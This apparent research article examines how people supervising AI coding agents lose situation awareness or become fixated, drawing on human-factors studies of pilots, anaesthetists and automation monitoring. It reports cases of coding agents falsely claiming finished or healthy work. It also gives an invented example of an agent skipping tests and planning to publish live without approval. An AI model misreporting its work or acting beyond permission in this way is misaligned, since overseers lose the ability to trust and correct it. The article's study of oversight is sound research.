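# Fixation and lost situation awareness in people supervising AI agents

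## What situation awareness and fixation mean

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what comes next. Fixation means failing to revise an assessment of the situation when evidence against it is available. Researchers developed both ideas while studying pilots, anaesthetists and power-station operators, who are responsible for processes they see mostly through instruments. Software developers are now in a similar position when they give a task to an AI system and read afterwards what it did.

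*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such job. A developer had a coding agent work on a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests without a failure, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded to a new branch in the main copy, so the pull request was unchanged.

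There was good reason to think the job was finished until the developer looked at the pull request itself. The page still showed conflicts (clashing edits that block a merge), and the developer asked why. Even then, the agent first tried another upload under the expected branch name, which again had no effect, before it found that it had the wrong repository.

Wrong reports of this kind are common. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions against the agents' own records, and 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. That figure doesn't show how many developers believed the reports. The detailed cases are biased because the researchers drew them from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, so they would leave out a developer who never opened the pull request.

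### Agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and changing things in its environment. Its overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what it does wrong. With coding agents, the overseer is usually also the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) see this as a difficulty in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, because the same person has to get a task done while judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

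The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this arrangement human supervisory control, with autopilots and industrial robots in mind. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its five stages. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors the execution, intervenes with new instructions or direct control if something goes wrong, and learns from the result for the next plan. When Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual agents, they found that the monitoring stage no longer fitted. Some developers did something else while the agent ran, a stage the researchers named Wait, and assessing the finished work had become a separate stage, Review. A developer who waits and then reviews has to reconstruct what happened while nobody was watching.

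For that, the developer relies on a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works and what state it is in. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, separates fairly stable knowledge of how things work from a model of the current situation, which needs constant updating. In the pull-request case, the stable part might be the belief that uploading a branch updates the pull request, which is true only of the branch that the pull request tracks. The current part is the belief that the changes have arrived. Looking at the page corrects the second belief but may leave the first intact, so the developer could make the same mistake again.

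### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers start from Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. The developer with the unfinished pull request could have gone wrong at any of these levels.

At the level of perception, the developer might not see where the upload went. An agent's interface usually shows the user an activity log of steps, reasons and results, but someone who reads only the closing message learns much less. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures how much is left out by comparing how well the same questions about the state of a task can be answered from agents' accumulated reports and from the full record of execution. Routine reports revealed far less than direct questions did. An agent may be able to answer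 a question about a failed attempt or a workaround, but an overseer who has not heard of it has no reason to ask.

Comprehension would fail if a developer saw the conflict notice but took it for a page that had not refreshed. In another case Yang and colleagues examined, an agent uploaded a fix to a live service and then reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it was for an older version of the code, and the new version had not started. A developer could read the whole result without understanding that the mismatched version labels meant the fix was not running.

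Projection fails when the developer knows that the merged code sits on a stray branch but does not foresee the consequences. The project's maintainers will find that they cannot merge the pull request. A later agent session working from the written record will proceed as if the conflicts were gone.

Researchers still disagree about what situation awareness covers and how to measure it. One method is the freeze probe, in which they stop a simulation, blank the displays and ask the operator about the current state. The "situational awareness" of AI models, meaning their knowledge of their own circumstances, is a different subject.

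### Fixation

A person can lack situation awareness without being fixated. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of research on accidents in complex systems, sets two conditions for fixation. The wrong assessment has to persist, and while it does, there have to be cues that could have led the person to revise it if they had noticed and properly interpreted them. The first assessment is usually reasonable given the little that was known early on, but the person doesn't revise it as the situation changes.

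By this standard, the developer with the pull request was not fixated, because the first contrary sign was enough to change their mind. The term also fits poorly when the agent leaves a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. In one database job that Yang and colleagues describe, two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but the code skipped a required step for tables that already had a certain kind of key. The gap was found later by reading the source code. A developer with no prompt to read the code is closer to uninformed than to fixated, although one could argue that the code was an available cue all along.

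Véronique De Keyser and David Woods distinguished three forms of fixation in 1990. In the form that Woods and colleagues call "this and nothing else", people hold to one explanation or strategy against all evidence. They keep repeating an action or rechecking the same instrument, often while remarking that it does not help. A developer in this state would tell the agent to resolve the merge conflicts a third and a fourth time, even though the resolved version has been in the wrong repository since the first attempt.

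"Everything but that" looks like the opposite, because the person jumps between many hypotheses but never reaches the right one. This makes their behaviour seem incoherent to an observer. Here the developer might suspect the browser, the hosting service, the tests and a colleague's recent edit, but never the destination of the upload.

In "everything is O.K." the person does not react at all. Several signs of trouble may be in plain view, but the person finds an innocent explanation for each. This form is probably the most worrying with AI agents, because the agent has already concluded in its closing message that all is well. Bystanders are also less likely to notice a person doing nothing than the repetitions of "this and nothing else."

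All three forms differ from never having noticed the decisive fact, though the two occur together in real incidents. Woods and colleagues reconstruct a case from a heart operation. The patient's blood pressure was high, so a physician started a pump-like controller to drip a pressure-lowering drug into the bloodstream. Someone had assembled the device so that the drug could flow freely, and only a closed valve further down the tube held it back. The controller sounded an alarm because it detected no drops. The physician found and opened the valve, and the drug ran through in a continuous stream. Since a stream has no separate drops, the controller gave the same alarm again, which seemed to mean that no drug was flowing. By now the pressure was falling, so the physician switched the controller off, which cut its power but left the tube open. The team searched for a cause, saw that the controller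 was off and looked elsewhere, while the systolic pressure fell from above 160 to below 60.

Part of this was a failure of perception. The sensor hid the drip chamber and an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag of fluid, so nobody saw the drug flowing. But the team could see the pressure falling and knew which drug could cause it. They ruled the drug out because in their mental model "off" meant that nothing was flowing. Removing the shield would have exposed the bag, but the team also needed to understand that the drug could flow when the switch was off. Woods and colleagues add that the emergency took up the attention the team would have needed to reconsider what "off" meant. The team treated the low pressure with well-chosen drugs, and the patient came to no harm. They noticed the nearly empty bag only when they were hanging another one beside it.

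Knowing the outcome makes it easy to judge people in such cases too harshly. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes a study in which anaesthesiologists read descriptions of identical care and rated it substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Anyone who decides afterwards that a cue "should" have changed an overseer's mind is open to the same bias. Discounting evidence is also often correct, because alarms can be false and a person who drops the current explanation at every odd reading never forms a coherent picture.

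This habit is usually sound, but it can fail on what researchers call garden-path problems, in which strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker cues for the right one come later. In the pull-request case, the strong early cues were 225 passing tests and the word "Done", and the weaker later cue was a notice on a web page.

According to the incident studies that Woods and colleagues cite, a person who comes to the situation fresh is usually the one who breaks a fixation. A developer working alone with an agent has no such person. The agent can sometimes partly fill that role. In the pull-request case, it eventually traced its own mistake, but only after the developer had raised a doubt.

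### The monitor's position

Three further terms describe how people end up with a wrong picture of an automated system. Complacency is checking the system less often than its risk of failure warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is relying on a system's recommendation, or on its lack of warnings, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A developer shows it by closing a task because the agent wrote "Done", or by assuming that a job is going well because no warning has appeared. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system do a task, instead of doing it themselves, take over more slowly or less well. They are out of practice and lack the detailed knowledge of the current state that comes from doing the work.

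Much of the thinking behind these terms goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

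Bainbridge's second objection would hold even for a monitor who never tired. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible when the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

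Taking over is also difficult because skills fade without use and knowledge of the current state takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in at once must act on minimal information when something is already wrong. Bainbridge therefore concluded that, ironically, the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

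Not all of this applies to coding agents. The half-hour limit concerns screens on which almost nothing happens, whereas Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person overseeing an agent faces more text than anyone can meaningfully review, arriving faster than anyone can read it. The objection about checking still applies fully. Bainbridge's worst cases of the takeover problem were processes that nobody can simply halt, such as an aircraft in flight. The problem is milder in most programming because a developer can usually stop the agent and take an hour to read, but this is no longer possible once the agent is changing a live service. Bainbridge did see one way to make detailed monitoring possible, which was to have the computer make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

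## Measuring what an operator knows: the navigation-aid experiment of 1995

Bainbridge argued, using examples from industrial plants and flight decks, that people who only watch a process know too little to take it over. To test this in an experiment, researchers have to measure what an operator knows about the system at a particular moment. Performance is a poor measure of this because it also depends on luck and speed. Asking operators afterwards is not much better, because people forget what they believed or adjust it to fit the outcome.

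Mica Endsley measured what operators knew by stopping the task partway through and asking them. In 1995 she and Esin Kiris used this method to study people who let an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, plan their route. Their experiment became standard evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem, although not all later results agree with it.

### Stopping the task

The best-known freeze probe is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Endsley describes the procedure in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The experimenter first analyses the job to list what the operator needs to know at each of the three levels (perception, comprehension and projection), then writes questions to cover the list. For example, the experimenter might ask a fighter pilot where the other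 aircraft are, which is the greatest threat, and where it will be in a minute.

The list has to be broad because a person can be right about one part of a situation and wrong about another. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley gives the example of the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon marked R on their chart, but in the flight computer R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later, worked out what had happened and turned back towards their course. They also knew their altitude, but they kept descending, and nothing indicates that they realised how close the ground was. By then, they would have scored well on a test that asked only about heading.

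Asking about a broad range of facts also makes it harder for participants to prepare. If they know which facts the experimenter will ask about, they watch those and neglect others, so their awareness looks better when they have only shifted their attention.

Participants practise with three to five stops of the simulation before the real trials. The simulation then runs for at least three to five minutes, so that they have time to understand the situation, before it halts at a random moment and the displays go blank. Everyone answers a random selection of the questions without conferring. The experimenter encourages guessing, because experienced operators also rely on educated guesses at work. After a fixed time, often two minutes, the simulation resumes.

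Meanwhile the computer has recorded the true state. An answer is correct if it is close enough to the recorded value, so a pilot's estimate of groundspeed might count if it is within 10 miles per hour. If the computer can't supply the right answer to a question about meaning or the near future, an expert who can see everything does. Questions left blank count as wrong. The result is the proportion of correct answers to each question under each condition. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per question are enough for each design.

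The stops, or just the prospect of them, might change how people work. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no stop. In the rest, they knew there might be one, and it came half the time. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. Their own losses were slightly higher when a possible stop never came, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only six pilots, a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

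A different problem with blanking the screen is that operators don't memorise everything on their displays, because they can look it up. An operator who knows where to find a value may have good control of the system and still fail a question about that value once the display is gone.

### Questions during the task, and self-ratings

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids that problem by leaving the displays on. The experimenter asks one question at a time while the task continues, and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. Someone who knows where to look will answer quickly. But answering adds work during the task, and because operators may delay a question until they are ready, the answers tend to come from quieter moments.

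Another option is to ask people to rate themselves afterwards. In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is U − (D − S), so an easy task raises it whether or not the person knew what was happening. Self-rating is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task, but people can't account for facts they don't know they missed.

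Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two probe methods, SAGAT and SPAM, across 243 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 94% of cases and SPAM in 64%. SPAM also interfered with the work in 40% of the studies that examined this. These figures favour SAGAT, which is Endsley's own method. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that the 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, and that the figure across all 152 SAGAT studies was 85.5%.

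*Measuring Situation Awareness* still recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, because more evidence supports its validity than that of any other tool. There is much less evidence that it gives consistent results, and reviewers disagree about whether it is intrusive. SAGAT also may not suit every job. Salmon reviewed measures for military command-and-control systems and found that no valid and reliable one yet existed for that setting.

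SART, which relies on self-ratings, does worse. Most studies that used it alongside probes found no significant correlation between the two. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness. Confidence was also a poor guide to detection among programmers checking a coding agent's work in 2026. People who did well at the task also tend to rate their awareness highly, even when their probe answers were poor.

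People who rate someone else's situation awareness may instead be judging that person's general ability. In a chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag report situation awareness ratings of 238 F-15 pilots by the pilots themselves, their peers and their supervisors. Peer and supervisor ratings correlated at about 0.9, while the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with the others at only 0.45 to 0.57. But the peers' ratings of situation awareness also correlated at 0.98 with their ratings of general ability as a fighter pilot.

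### The navigation experiment

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* reports an experiment by Endsley and Kiris. Participants made a series of navigation decisions for a car journey, and the researchers varied how much an expert system decided for them. At the lowest level of automation, people worked without help. With decision support, the system recommended and the person chose. At the next level, the system chose but needed the person's consent, and at the level above, it acted unless the person vetoed the choice. Under full automation, the person had no say. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

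People who had worked with the expert system scored lower on awareness than those who had navigated manually, but only on questions about comprehension. They could report the basic facts about as well as anyone else but were less able to say what those facts meant for the journey. The loss was greatest under full automation and smaller where people had made part of the decision themselves.

Decision times after the failure followed a similar pattern. People who had been using full automation took longer to decide than people who had navigated manually throughout, and those who had used intermediate levels of automation were slowed less. Low awareness and slow takeover therefore occurred together, as expected if automation leaves operators out of the loop.

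Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to pick a route must compare the options and work out which facts matter. If the system picks the route, the person can read the same facts and agree without making that comparison, and still has to make it when the system fails.

Endsley lists two other ways automation can reduce awareness: people stop watching closely, or the system no longer gives them the feedback they had when they worked by hand. Neither fits this experiment well. Either should have lowered the perception scores too, but those did not drop. Still, the researchers inferred passivity from the pattern of scores rather than observing it directly, and a short navigation task in a laboratory has little in common with a shift in a control room.

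If the explanation is right, someone who supervises an AI agent by reading its activity log could read every line, remember it accurately and still not understand the state of the work. Requiring the agent to ask for approval before each action might not help, because a person can approve a finished proposal without thinking through the alternatives.

### Which part of the work to automate

The levels in the navigation experiment ran along a single scale from manual to automatic. Endsley and David Kaber next divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* described the first results in 1997, and *Level of automation effects on performance,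 situation awareness and workload* (1999) was the full paper.

Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate each box before it arrived. There were always too many, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and each time the student controlled the task manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

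In normal operation, students got through the most boxes when they planned for themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. One such level of automation was batch processing, in which a student queued boxes for the computer to handle. But when the automation failed, students recovered worst from batch processing and from automated decision making, which also involved a queue. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who could plan ahead concentrated on future boxes and missed what was happening at the moment.

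The awareness scores are harder to reconcile with the navigation experiment. Again only comprehension differed between levels of automation, but this time it was better when the computer made or shared in the selection, even under full automation, than when students did everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the lower workload, which gave students more time to look at the boxes. Automated decision making led to good comprehension but slow recovery, so a high awareness score did not guarantee a quick takeover.

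The two experiments may be compatible. In the navigation task, deciding was most of the work, so people who handed over the decisions missed the thinking that produces understanding. The students with the boxes were overloaded, and relieving them of some work gave them time to understand more. The freezes and the failures also took place in separate trials, so nobody measured what a student knew just before the automation failed.

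Alternating between manual and automated control does not seem to be an easy remedy. In a follow-up experiment reported in *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, Kaber switched thirty people between manual control and five of the levels of automation, with the automation running for anywhere from none to all of the time. The share of time spent under automation had little effect on awareness compared with the level of automation.

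### More automation, slower recovery?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to look for a general pattern. They ranked each system by its degree of automation. This rises as a machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more of the work within any stage.

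A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but when the automation failed, people performed worse and had lower situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An AI agent is well past that point, since it chooses its actions and carries them out.

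Many researchers treat this trade-off as established, but Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning do not. Johnson (2025), for example, uses it to argue for human-centred industrial systems. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so a result from moving boxes on a screen can't just be scaled up to a power station. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered some of Kaber's own doubts about the approach by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others.

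Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for the trade-off in a realistic simulation of nuclear process control and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test because the study used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, and assessed awareness inappropriately. There may also have been too few participants to detect an effect. Wickens and colleagues added that the operators' subjective ratings did show the expected pattern.

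The reply gives good reasons to discount the negative result, but it adds no positive evidence from complex work. The trade-off is a good reason for designers of AI agent oversight to test how people cope when an agent goes wrong, but it is too uncertain to use for predicting how badly they will cope.

### Is situation awareness only a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that terms such as situation awareness and complacency replace one broad expression with another without identifying a psychological mechanism. If investigators conclude that a crew crashed because it lost situation awareness, and their evidence for the loss is that the crew failed to notice something and crashed, they have only renamed the accident. Such explanations are also very hard to refute, because investigators can describe almost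 any mishap in these terms once they know what the crew should have noticed.

At the 1995 conference, Charles Billings had already warned against using situation awareness to explain human error because the reasoning is circular. He added that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction." In his view, researchers can measure how people acquire information and what they come to know about specific conditions.

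Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008. They pointed out that researchers can test it against the truth by comparing what an operator believes with the actual state of the system. They also argued that it is distinct from performance. Two operators may do equally well in routine work but differ in what they understand, and the difference shows only when something unexpected happens. The concept also helps with diagnosis, since a person who is overloaded needs a different remedy from one who has time to spare but misunderstands the display.

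Gary Reid had made a related point at the 1995 conference, that a theoretical construct of this kind is more or less useful rather than true or false. A measure of it gains support when it shows differences where they are expected and not elsewhere.

The two sides seem to be talking about different uses of the term. A freeze probe records what people know before anything has gone wrong, so the score doesn't depend on the outcome. Investigators have no such scores after an accident, so they can use "lost situation awareness" only to summarise the particular things people got wrong. They still have to explain how people came to believe those things.

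Measuring awareness separately from performance also lets researchers test how closely the two are related. In the review that compared the probe methods, Endsley reported large correlations, averaging about 0.46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that this average included only correlations that were statistically significant or close to it. When they included all 241 reported correlations, the average fell to 0.29.

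Endsley had also given a paper the top score for prediction if it contained at least one significant correlation. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, which was typical, a single test has a 41% chance of finding a significant correlation. For a paper that reports three correlations, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. Reporting more correlations therefore made the concept appear to predict better.

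A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. This means that about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared) is associated with variation in awareness. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

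A modest correlation is compatible with the defence by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, since performance also depends on skill and luck, and routine work may not require much understanding. But it means a better awareness score is weak evidence of better oversight. Anyone evaluating an interface should also count how many of the agent's errors people catch.

### Six questions for the overseer of a coding agent

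This invented example shows how a freeze probe might work with a coding agent. An agent is moving an online shop to a new payment provider. After 40 minutes, the experimenter pauses the agent, blanks the overseer's screen and asks six questions, two for each level. The correct answers come from the full execution record and an expert who has examined the code.

| Level | Question | True state | Overseer's answer | Score |
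|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which copy of the shop is the agent changing? | The test copy | The test copy | 1 |
| Perception | How many tests did the agent skip in the last run, to within two? | 12 | None | 0 |
| Comprehension | Why did the agent install an older version of the payment software? | The newest version clashes with the tax calculator | It clashes with the tax calculator | 1 |
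| Comprehension | Which part of the shop do the test results leave unchecked? | Refunds | Nothing | 0 |
| Projection | What will the agent do when it has finished editing? | Publish to the live shop without asking | Ask for approval to publish | 0 |
| Projection | What will happen to the first customer who requests a refund? | The request will fail | The refund will go through | 0 |

The overseer scores one out of two for perception, one out of two for comprehension and zero out of two for projection. The total of two out of six is less informative than the individual answers. Three of the four mistakes are probably connected, because the overseer didn't know about the skipped tests and so assumed that the tests covered refunds and that refunds would work. The mistake about publishing is a separate one about what the agent has permission to do.

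The right fix for the skipped tests depends on whether the overseer could have known about them. Richard Pew, another speaker at the 1995 conference, distinguished ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly, from the awareness a person could attain with the available information and the awareness they actually have. If the activity log listed the 12 tests, the overseer fell short of what was attainable, and training or a clearer layout might help. If the log contained only a message that the tests had passed, even the most careful reader would have given the same answer, and the designers need to change what the log shows.

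A coding agent is better suited to freeze probes than an aircraft in flight because it is usually easy to pause. Blanking the screen is less realistic, though, because overseers can normally consult the log. An experimenter could therefore ask other overseers the same questions with the log open, as in SPAM, and time their answers. Remembering how many tests were skipped hardly matters if overseers can find out in ten seconds, but if it takes five minutes, few are likely to look during ordinary work.

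The questions can also change what an overseer looks for. Someone who has just been asked about skipped tests will probably check for them as soon as the screen comes back, so a real study would draw questions at random from a much longer list. It would also need far more than one participant before its results could serve, for example, as an acceptance test for an oversight interface. Endsley's rule of thumb is 30 to 60 answers to each question for every version of the interface.

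## Experiments on monitoring reliable automation

Outside the laboratory, overseers have to notice without being prompted that the automation has missed something. Around 1990, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America designed an experiment to measure how well people do this. They gave participants an automated monitor, warned them that it would miss some faults, and counted how many of the missed faults the participants caught.

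The experiment first appeared in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992). Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) added a second experiment in a journal article, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, and presented the results as the first evidence that complacency affects performance. Until then, complacency had mostly been a label in incident reports.

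### A green light that stayed on

Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 did three tasks at once, each in its own window on a screen. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre. In another, they switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in an aircraft's two main tanks at a set level, and occasionally a pump stopped for a minute. The third window showed four temperature and pressure meters with pointers that normally wavered around the middle of the scale. During a fault, one pointer wavered around a different point.

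A computer monitored the meters. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light above the meters stayed on even though the pointer was off centre. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the key for that meter, after which the fault disappeared by itself.

Participants completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 faults in each block. In the first ten blocks, the automation's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in each block for half of that group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. In the last two blocks, it caught no faults in either group.

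All participants had first practised the three tasks by hand, and both groups had detected most of the faults. The researchers then told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, since a computer would handle the meters. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for the faults it missed.

People whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed on average, while people whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later block. Reaction times were the same, so the constant group had not traded accuracy for speed. Paying less attention to the meters did not make them better at the joystick or fuel tasks either.

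It made no significant difference whether the constant automation missed two faults per block or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, but it fitted the idea they had started from, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. On this account, people form a view of a device when they first meet it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way, so how consistently it behaves matters more than how well it performs.

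The commitment can't be the whole explanation, though. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the meters, and they detected almost all the faults whether reliability varied or not. Those with constant reliability should have formed the same fixed view of the automation as their counterparts in the first experiment, so competition from other tasks must also play a part. But competition alone doesn't explain the first experiment, because both groups had the same three tasks. The problem seems to require both competing tasks and automation so steady that people have no reason to reconsider their view of it.

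When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group. This part of the experiment comes closest to fixation, because the automation missed 32 faults in a row and some people still left the meters to it. The earlier misses lasted only ten seconds each, which is too short to say that anyone persisted in a wrong assessment.

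The report also found that people and automation performed better together when the automation's reliability varied, and a rough calculation agrees. The better of the constant systems caught 14 of 16 faults, and if its users caught 33% of the other two, the total was about 14.7. The varying system caught only 11.5 on average, but its users caught 82% of the rest, which brought the total to about 15.2. The calculation is rough because the 33% is an average over both constant levels.

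That is a poor argument for making automation less reliable. A system with constant reliability that caught 15 of 16 faults would have done slightly better, even with the same inattentive users. The report warns that even if automation were between 99% and 100% reliable, complacency could limit performance once the automation failed completely.

### One failure in half an hour

Automation that misses two faults every ten minutes is unreliable by aircraft standards, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people doing all three tasks noticed the failure. People who watched for engine faults without automation did better.

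People with three tasks were also more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. So were people who did only a simple visual vigilance task, the kind of work behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit. People who watched only the engine display did equally well early and late. Overseers can apparently lose track of a system because they have too much else to do or too little to look at. Neither problem appeared when people watched a moderately complex display with no competing work.

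Each participant faced only one failure, so the study can't show whether someone who missed it would have caught the next one. But participants also missed this rare failure, which answers the objection that those in earlier experiments had merely grown used to frequent errors without consequences.

### How often is it worth looking?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal is not enough to show complacency, because nobody can watch three windows at once and even a sensible person will miss some faults. A researcher has to work out how often a person ought to look, given their other tasks, and then show that the person looked less often than that. Without this comparison, calling someone complacent only blames them. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki write that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor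 systems design."

A small model illustrates the reasoning. Suppose each check costs *c*, faults that the automation misses arrive at a rate of *r* per minute, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed costs *k*. If the overseer checks every *T* minutes, the checks cost *c*/*T* per minute. A fault can arrive at any point between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 minutes on average, and the delays cost *rkT*/2 per minute. The total is

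*c*/*T* + *rkT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*))

The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the average time between faults, so if faults become a hundred times rarer, the overseer should check a tenth as often. The figures below are invented and assume that a check takes one minute of the overseer's time and that each minute of delay in catching a fault adds one minute of repair work.

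| | One fault per 50 minutes | One fault per 5,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time before the overseer finds a fault | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Checks for every fault found | 5 | 50 |
| Cost of checks and delays per hour | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

The more reliable system is better overall because it costs a tenth as much to run and watch. But its faults last ten times as long, even though the overseer has done nothing unreasonable. Anyone who investigates a fault afterwards will see an error that sat in plain view for 50 minutes. The overseer also finds nothing in 49 out of 50 checks, which makes the next check feel even less worthwhile.

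An overseer who bears only part of the loss from a delay has reason to check even less often. If the overseer bears a quarter of the loss, the best interval between checks for the overseer is twice the best interval for the organisation. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research on the same conflict in terms of pay. Reviewing output that is almost always correct takes effort, so the pay needed to keep people doing it consistently rises sharply as the AI improves. The researchers conclude that a rational manager might postpone adopting the better system, use it without review and accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

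The square-root rule assumes that harm builds up steadily until someone finds the fault. That assumption did not hold in the flight simulation, where each fault vanished after ten seconds and a later look was worthless. Someone who looks every ten seconds catches every fault, while someone who looks every 20 seconds catches half of them for half the effort. Since benefit and effort fall in proportion as the interval grows, the best strategy is either to look every ten seconds or not to look at all, depending on whether the benefit outweighs the effort.

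Many real dangers have deadlines like this. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* uses the example of a robotic car. If the car makes the right decision 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. At 99.99%, the driver would have to step in on only one day in 100. The square-root rule would then let the driver look at the road a tenth as often, which is far too seldom when a crash takes seconds. The driver must watch constantly for an event that almost never happens, and people are bad at that. An AI agent allowed to publish to a live service poses the same problem, because checking its work the next morning is too late.

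The deadline may also explain a result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004), which calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was. The paper then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, and so not optimally. But they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent.

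This fits the 1992 results. The gap between the two groups widened because people with varying automation learned to watch the meters and improved, passing 80% after the fourth block, while people with constant automation did not learn to and stayed at a low level. This differs somewhat from the usual account, in which good automation gradually lulls an attentive person.

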